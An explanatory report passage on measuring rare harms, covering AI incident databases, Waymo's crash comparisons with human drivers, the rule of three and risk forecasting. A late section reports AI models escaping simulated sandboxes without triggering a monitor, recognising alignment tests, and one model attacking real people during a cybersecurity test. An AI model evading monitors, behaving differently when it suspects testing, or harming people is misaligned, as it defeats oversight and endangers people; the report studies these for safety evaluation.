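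### AI incident reports have the same gap

AI incident databases also lack a denominator for the amount of use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm and how often people report that harm. If reported incidents triple while use doubles, and people are as likely to report an incident as before, harm per use has risen by half.

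The main public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and volunteers. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. If one of them changed what they looked for, the risk from AI could therefore appear to change.

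Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. The count from the database was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The matches for 2025 included individual cases, safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on user numbers from OpenAI. One company can therefore greatly raise the count by publishing a figure, even if its chatbot has become no more dangerous.

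Disproportionality analysis could work around the missing denominator, but it needs many reports. Suppose 50 of the 1,200 incidents involve one chatbot, and 60 involve a certain harm. The expected number involving both is 2.5. The chatbot would need at least seven such incidents before its IC<sub>025</sub> rose above 0.

The method would also miss a harm that all chatbots cause equally often. It assumes that most of the other products in the database do not cause the reaction, which is reasonable for thousands of unrelated medicines but not for a few chatbots with similar training. If every chatbot encouraged self-harm at the same rate, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would trigger an alert.

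Analysts can instead estimate exposure from other data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses miles driven for self-driving cars and, for deepfakes, the number of people who have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Bookmarks are a weak substitute for use, because someone can bookmark a program and never run it, or make thousands of fake videos without bookmarking anything. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Drug companies do something similar when they label a frequency "not known".

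AI companies could often supply the missing number. A drug company can't observe every dose patients take, but a company that runs a chatbot can count its conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive incident data on their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse data the company keeps private. A developer that releases a model for download can't count its use this way. Even a complete log would not show what a user did after the conversation ended.

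Current reporting laws fill only part of this gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but no EU body has to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious incidents. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports.

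A regulator could require developers to report the number of conversations along with the number of incidents, broken down by type of use. Without the number of conversations, it could not tell whether a system had met a limit of one failure per million conversations, and a lack of reports might mean only that nobody had complained. For the gravest harms, the regulator could copy EMA's list of designated medical events, serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA gives reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics. A similar list for AI could include an agent copying itself to an outside server, so that a single report would be enough to start an investigation.

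## Comparing with a human baseline: self-driving car reports

Self-driving car companies know how many miles their cars have driven, so they can calculate a crash rate. Drug regulators and the operators of AI incident databases usually can't calculate a comparable rate. The car companies can also compare their rate with the rate for human drivers, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades. A regulator could use that comparison to set a threshold, requiring a car or another AI system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces.

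Reports on self-driving cars mainly use these units:

| Unit | Who requires or publishes it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | Companies must report crashes to the federal government; some publish their mileage | Dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash |
| Miles per disengagement | California required the data until April 2026 | Why the test driver took over |
| Percentage fewer crashes than human drivers | Companies and insurance researchers | The crash rate itself, and which humans are in the comparison |

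### Crash reports and the miles behind them

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and of cars with driver assistance that a person has to supervise. Under the third amended version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a crash in which a car using driver assistance had to be towed, unless someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the government for scaling back the requirements. After such a change, the number of reports can fall even if the number of crashes stays the same.

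According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), self-driving companies reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its rate.

Even then, a comparison with human drivers can mislead if it uses the number of crashes instead of the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo points out that this is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look about a third worse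 than human drivers if compared with 1.9, and about a quarter better if compared with 3.3.

Miles per crash is a misleading unit for a different reason. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of guidelines for this kind of research. One self-driving car goes 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for its human benchmark. Another goes 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes and the second has 50% fewer. Logarithms avoid this problem because inverting a rate only changes the sign of its logarithm. The gains are 0.12 and 0.30 nines whether the rate is written as miles per crash or crashes per mile.

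### Why California dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's automatic mode switches off because it detects a failure, or when a test driver takes over for safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report their disengagements and test miles every year. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gave a simple score for ranking companies.

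The score depended heavily on what companies told their drivers to do. Suppose two companies each test identical cars for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to take over only when a crash is close, and they do so five times. The first company scores 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second 20,000, although the first is testing more safely.

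The reports also left out cars in commercial service. The data announced in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covered more than 9 million miles, all driven under testing permits. Companies with a permit to deploy their cars did not have to report disengagements, so the public had no disengagement figures for the taxis people were riding in.

The DMV ended the requirement in April 2026. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. Companies must now report:

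- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure
- cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- hard braking on faster roads, during testing only
- total miles driven.

Companies had lobbied for the narrower definition of a takeover, partly because the old one was a burden. Some of the old ambiguity remains, because companies still have to judge whether a driver was responding to a failure or just being careful. The reports on stopped cars more clearly provide information the DMV lacked. According to the California State Assembly briefing, such stops had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from news reports and social media.

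### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes that other people caused. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison.

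| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Relative risk | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.3 |

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average three. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix of streets would average five. A fleet with one crash per million miles then has 80% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted benchmark, compared with 67% fewer than the citywide average. Crash rates are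 also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are yearly averages.

The other large adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the 82% figure would be about 74%, or 0.58 nines. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer on those outcomes than they are.

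Waymo also publishes 95% intervals. Its 82% reduction means 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024. If we treat the human figure as exact, chance variation in Waymo's count gives an interval of roughly 79% to 85%, or 0.68 to 0.81 nines. For serious injuries, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the interval is roughly 85% to 99%, or 0.8 to 2.0 nines. The width of this interval is easier to see in nines than in percentages. At the low end, Waymo's serious-injury crashes are about 7 times rarer than those of human drivers, and at the high end they are about 90 times rarer.

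The figures for single cities can be even less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 15% of the time.

A percentage reduction also depends on the human crash rate. Waymo had more injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its percentage reduction was larger in Atlanta (87% compared with 71%) because the human rate there is more than three times as high. A regulator who required "70% fewer crashes than human drivers" would therefore allow far more crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix.

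The total also combines kinds of crash with very different reductions. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a 96% reduction. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a 48% reduction.

Outside researchers have found a smaller benefit. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes their study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a gain of 0.50 nines. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to this average, although Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

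Critics also question how far the results apply. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may describe a different system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) also quotes him saying that remote staff still help the cars. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is a fair statistical point, but it means the 82% figure doesn't show whether the newest software is better or worse than the average.

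### How 82% reads in other units

The same injury result could appear in a headline as any of these:

- 82% fewer injury crashes
- 0.18 times as many injury crashes
- 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles
- one injury crash every 1.5 million miles instead of every 265,000
- a risk per mile that is 0.00031 percentage points lower
- 0.74 of a nine safer.

The percentage reduction is the easiest to understand, but it becomes harder to interpret as cars improve. If Waymo halved its crashes, the reduction would rise from 82% to 91%. Halving them again would raise it to 95.5%, which looks like half as much progress. In nines, each halving adds the same amount, 0.3.

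Reimer thinks matching human drivers is a reasonable start, but that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. If a magnitude means a factor of ten, or one nine, Waymo's injury record is slightly less than one magnitude better than that of human drivers.

### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive a long way without one. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to go to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has that chance of a death on each mile, its reliability per mile, R, is 99.9999989%. The chance of driving n miles without a death is R<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse, the fleet has to go so far that this chance falls to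 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) ≈ 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet does have deaths, at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

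Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, just short of 275 million. Its fleet was already driving over 4 million miles a week when its total was about 170 million, so it almost certainly passed 275 million in July.

But the mark applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. According to the California State Assembly, self-driving companies had reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021. Waymo does not test deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

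A threshold tied to human drivers also becomes easier to meet when people drive worse. The US had about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which would lower the required distance to about 250 million miles.

California's 2026 rules require much less driving, 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, before a company can remove the test driver. Even if nobody were hurt in those miles, that would show only that the injury-crash rate was below about 60 per million miles, roughly 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. The DMV therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the company's safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough.

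### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas.

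Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. It made changes and resumed the rides starting in late July, but the DMV found that its cars kept entering construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that an earlier recall over the same problem was the sixth for Waymo's fleet. Other recalls involved flooded roads and stopped school buses.

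None of this appears in the 82%, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the November incidents, and its human benchmark excludes freeways anyway. An average can also barely change when failures do hurt people. If ten Waymo cars entered one closure on the same night and each had an injury crash, the total would rise from 183 to 193, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Cars that run the same software can fail together, as can copies of one AI model. Three cars failing at the same road closure suggests a shared flaw, but a rate per million miles doesn't show how many cars that flaw could affect at once.

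California's new reports on stopped cars are better suited to failures that affect several cars at once. Companies must state whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, how long they blocked the road and whether they obstructed an emergency vehicle. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Under the new rules, the DMV would learn that the stops happened together.

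### A "careful and competent" driver

Some legal safety standards for self-driving cars don't use numbers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. California's rules let the DMV act when testing poses an "unreasonable risk".

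A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal American crashes. If sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, leaving those crashes out would lower the benchmark from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to about 0.64. A fleet would then have to drive about 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

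That is only a rough estimate, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and paying attention. Waymo has the same problem with its model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. It can compare its software with this driver in individual conflicts but can't calculate a crash rate for the driver.

One advantage of having no number is that a court or an inspector can apply the British standard to a single act. A careful driver would not go through the cones into a construction site, so a car that does so falls below the standard even if nobody is hurt. But the standard does not specify how often a fleet may fall below it. People who drive into a closure answer for their own mistake, whereas the same software drives every car in Waymo's fleet, for millions of miles a week in total, and will eventually make almost every kind of mistake at least once.

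Waymo uses a separate safety case, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", to decide whether to release new software. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check whether that process worked, and doesn't treat the 82% as proof that its cars are safe enough either.

### Which AI systems have a human baseline

A human baseline is usable when people already do the same task and someone records both their mistakes and how often they do the task. A company that replaces customer-service staff with a chatbot can compare wrong refunds per thousand requests. A hospital can give an AI system old scans and compare the tumours it misses with those the radiologists missed. The comparison is much harder for a chatbot that talks to people in distress, because nobody counts the similar conversations people have with friends and relatives, or records how often those conversations make things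 worse.

Even a good baseline limits only the harm per use, not the total. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it increased overall driving by more than 80%, but an 80% increase in driving would not cancel an 80% cut in the crash rate. At 0.18 times the human injury rate, Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. Few people would take taxis that much more often, but AI can make other tasks so cheap that use grows far more. If a chatbot gives harmful advice a fifth as often as a human adviser and people ask it ten times as many questions, the harm doubles.

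For new catastrophic risks, there may be no human rate. People can't copy themselves to an outside server, so "no more often than a human" can't serve as a limit on an AI agent that could. People have tried to make biological weapons, but so rarely that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack without AI is mostly guesswork. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a rule that AI must not raise the risk above its old level could put the limit anywhere in that range, which spans two nines. Companies that measure marginal risk face the same uncertainty in their baselines.

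Aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde from an accident record, but a regulator has no such record when choosing an absolute limit for a harm that has never happened.

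## How much evidence a threshold demands

Checking a limit of one failure in a billion takes ten million times as much testing as checking a limit of one in a hundred. For the rarest harms nobody can do that much testing, so developers and regulators rely on extrapolation, expert judgement and calculation instead. The errors in these methods can be larger than the risk they are used to estimate.

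### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through N independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure probability still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, it is the value of q that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

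q ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Limit on the failure rate | Nines | Tests without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 2 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | About 3 billion |

Aviation's limit is one failure per billion flight hours, so each test is an hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The same arithmetic gives the 275 million miles that a self-driving fleet has to cover without a death.

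Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many tests, whereas adding a nine to the threshold takes ten times as many.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many systems that meet the limit. Suppose a regulator permits a failure rate of 0.1% and requires 2,995 tests without a failure. A system with half the permitted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time. A system would need to be about 58 times as safe as the limit, or 1.8 nines better, to have a 95% chance of passing. A rule that allows one failure is fairer, but it requires about 4,740 tests to give the same confidence. Under that rule, a system ten times as safe as the limit would pass 92% of the time, compared with 74% under the rule that allows none.

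Small tests easily miss rare bugs. *Five Nine Problems*, an engineer's blog post, describes code that failed on 1 input in 65,536. The bug got past a code review and limited random testing, then caused a failure within an hour of release. Testing would have needed about 196,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The rule also assumes the tests are independent. In Anthropic's Siren test, five of six Claude models had no misaligned uses with all the extra protections. If each model ran about 1,700 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.18%. But Anthropic built those scenarios from 26 environments, or about 65 scenarios per environment. If results within an environment had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,700 scenarios would provide as much evidence as about 230 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1.3%. If a model always behaved the same way throughout an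 environment, there would be only 26 independent tests and the bound would be 11%.

### What software engineers concluded

Around 1990, some safety-critical computer systems were required to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could show that software met such a limit. Direct testing takes far too long, and so does the testing needed for reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs.

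Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions outvote one that fails. The reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently. Checking that assumption for a failure rate of one in a billion would take as much testing as checking the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that a system known only to have run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again. A year without failure therefore supports about even odds of a second, which is far from nine nines per hour. Even if a program were that reliable, nobody could demonstrate it by running the program.

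Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

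### Combining tests with other evidence

Engineers usually have evidence about a program beyond its test results, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof of some property, or years of experience with similar products. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a system goes into operation, but reported that methods were improving.

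Bayes' rule shows how much prior evidence can add to testing. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a small program has no dangerous fault, and know nothing about how often a fault would cause a failure. The program then runs a million times without failing. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in a million runs, because a more frequent fault would have shown up by now and a much rarer one would add little to the chance of failure on the next run. Such a fault has a 37% chance of going undetected for a million runs. Even then, the chance of failure on the next run is only about 4 in 100 million, compared with about 1 in a million without the reviewers' evidence.

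That is a gain of 1.4 nines, but all of it comes from the reviewers' 90%, so someone has to justify that figure. Reviewers can sometimes justify it for a short program with a proof, but nobody could plausibly do so for a large language model, because people keep finding prompts that make such models misbehave.

The argument is more useful for a simple safeguard around a model. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems in which a complex component has a simple backup that might be perfect. For both to fail, the complex component has to fail and the backup has to contain a flaw. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden bank transfer in 1 task in 1,000, and engineers see a 1% chance that the program blocking such transfers has any flaw. The chance of a forbidden transfer is then at most

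1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per task

This avoids the usual trouble with adding nines across barriers, because the agent's behaviour on a given task can't change whether the blocking program has a flaw. But the 1% is a judgement about one program, and no number of tests can confirm it. Adding the nines also requires the engineers' doubts about the program to be unrelated to their doubts about the agent.

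### Why tests of AI give weaker evidence

The rule of three applies to inputs drawn at random from the same mix that the system will receive in use, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. A million ordinary conversations without a failure would put the failure rate for ordinary conversations below 3 in a million. If an attacker then found a prompt that made the system fail half the time, the test would have given no warning of it.

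Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new model. This is manageable for brief conversations if someone can check them all, since a chatbot with a million conversations a day takes only three days to produce the 3 million needed for six nines. Agents that work for a day at a time are much harder to test, because 3 million day-long tasks would keep 10,000 agents busy for 300 days. By then, the developer would probably have released a new model.

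Checking the results introduces errors. An automatic checker that wrongly flags 1 safe conversation in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million conversations. Missed failures are worse, because they make a system look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A developer who counted only alerts would have missed at least 45% of these attempts. These figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and they exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

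Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but if it does, much of the evidence could be lost. Suppose a model suspects a test 96% of the time, behaves perfectly whenever it does, and might misbehave otherwise. Of 1,000 clean tests, only 40 would then provide evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would be about 7% (1.1 nines) instead of 0.3% (2.5 nines).

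Nobody has published the figures that would show how close Mythos 5.2 is to this worst case. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research thought that test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, meant it could learn little about that model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

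Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A regulator who followed this advice would give more weight to a failure than to a pass when the model recognised the test.

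### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test can give more information if the developer asks each question many times. A prompt that the model refuses once may still produce a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among far more prompts.

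The forecast relies on a regular pattern at the dangerous end of the range. In the terms used here, each prompt has a number of nines against producing the behaviour. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, the nines of the worst prompt shrink by about the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has six nines and the worst of 1,000 has four. The nines have shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 2.7 nines for the worst of 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000:

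| Number of prompts | Nines of the worst prompt | Chance that it works on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1.7% |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, because the result would depend too much on luck if they used only the worst one.

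The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Its errors were measured in base-10 logarithms, which for small probabilities are the same as nines. The comparison method fits a standard curve to all the prompts instead of just the most dangerous ones.

| Forecast | Average error, in nines | Error of the comparison method |
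|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst prompt gets a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts that often draw out a key harmful word | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 nines is a factor of 50. But 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the others must have missed by a very wide margin. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the comparison method. The method was also more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of 0.17 nines.

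If a forecast of five nines could easily be wrong by one or two nines, a developer would have to forecast six or seven nines to be reasonably confident of meeting a legal limit of five.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would take six. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would require the tests the method is meant to replace. They also assume that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt.

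### Building a risk estimate from parts

Analysts need a risk model to estimate how many people an AI model's dangerous answers would hurt, even if they can perfectly forecast how often it gives them. The non-profit SaferAI has built several risk models for cyberattacks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare SaferAI's method with their own and report on a workshop with 22 experts.

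SaferAI starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware. It then splits the expected damage into factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of several steps, such as getting into a network and then gaining control of more of its computers. SaferAI estimates each factor for attackers without AI, mostly from historical data. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together, which gives a range for the total.

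A small change at each step of an attack can have a large effect on its overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, it succeeds 7.8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates the chance of each step by 30% overestimates the overall chance by a factor of 3.7.

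Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose analysts don't know whether a new AI model will give attackers a 90% chance at all five steps or a 10% chance at all five. Each step averages 50%, so an analyst who assumes independence gets 3.1% again. The true average chance of a successful attack is about 30%, because the attack succeeds 59% of the time in one case and almost never in the other. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk by nearly one nine. Modelling the connections is laborious, though, because five factors have 10 pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

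Jackson and colleagues use a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a regulator's limit. This is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but a standard one can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attacks. It can also require many probabilities, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes.

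Both methods need numbers from experts, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well. SaferAI has tried using language models as substitute experts. The models' probability estimates roughly matched those of human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower. Jackson and colleagues warn that this approach is circular because it uses AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems.

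Critics of SaferAI's method think experts would do better to look at the new model and estimate the total yearly damage directly. Multiplying narrow estimates can leave out whatever matters most. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. An expert making a single overall estimate can account for these changes, but a fixed formula can't. The critics also aren't reassured that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. Experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about the formula, and using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement.

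SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that splitting a question up gave better results. When experts answer one broad question, each may be imagining a different attack. A formula also shows which step contributes most to the risk, so defenders know where to spend money. SaferAI concedes it hasn't shown that the gain from easier questions outweighs the errors from combining the answers, and hopes to use direct estimates as a check.

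The dispute is hard to settle because there are few outcomes to compare with the estimates. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened. The critics' objection seems strongest for thresholds because they depend on the total risk, whereas a formula that leaves out an important effect may still rank safeguards correctly. The experts at the workshop pointed out that a risk model covers only the scenarios someone chose to include, so its total is closer to a lower bound on the risk, while a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. Some also doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such sparse data, and hoped at best for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

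### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Any calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the example of arguments that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. Their point applies to any very small risk:

total risk = chance the model is right × calculated risk + chance the model is wrong × risk if it is wrong

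Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The total is

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

The developer has five nines rather than nine. The calculated risk is a ten-thousandth of the total, so reducing it to one in a trillion would barely change the total. The chance of a serious mistake would have to be below one in a million to bring the total down to about one in a billion, and hardly anyone can claim that for an argument about a new technology. Boeing's calculation for the 787's batteries was wrong by a factor of at least 200, even though engineers understand batteries far better than they understand AI models.

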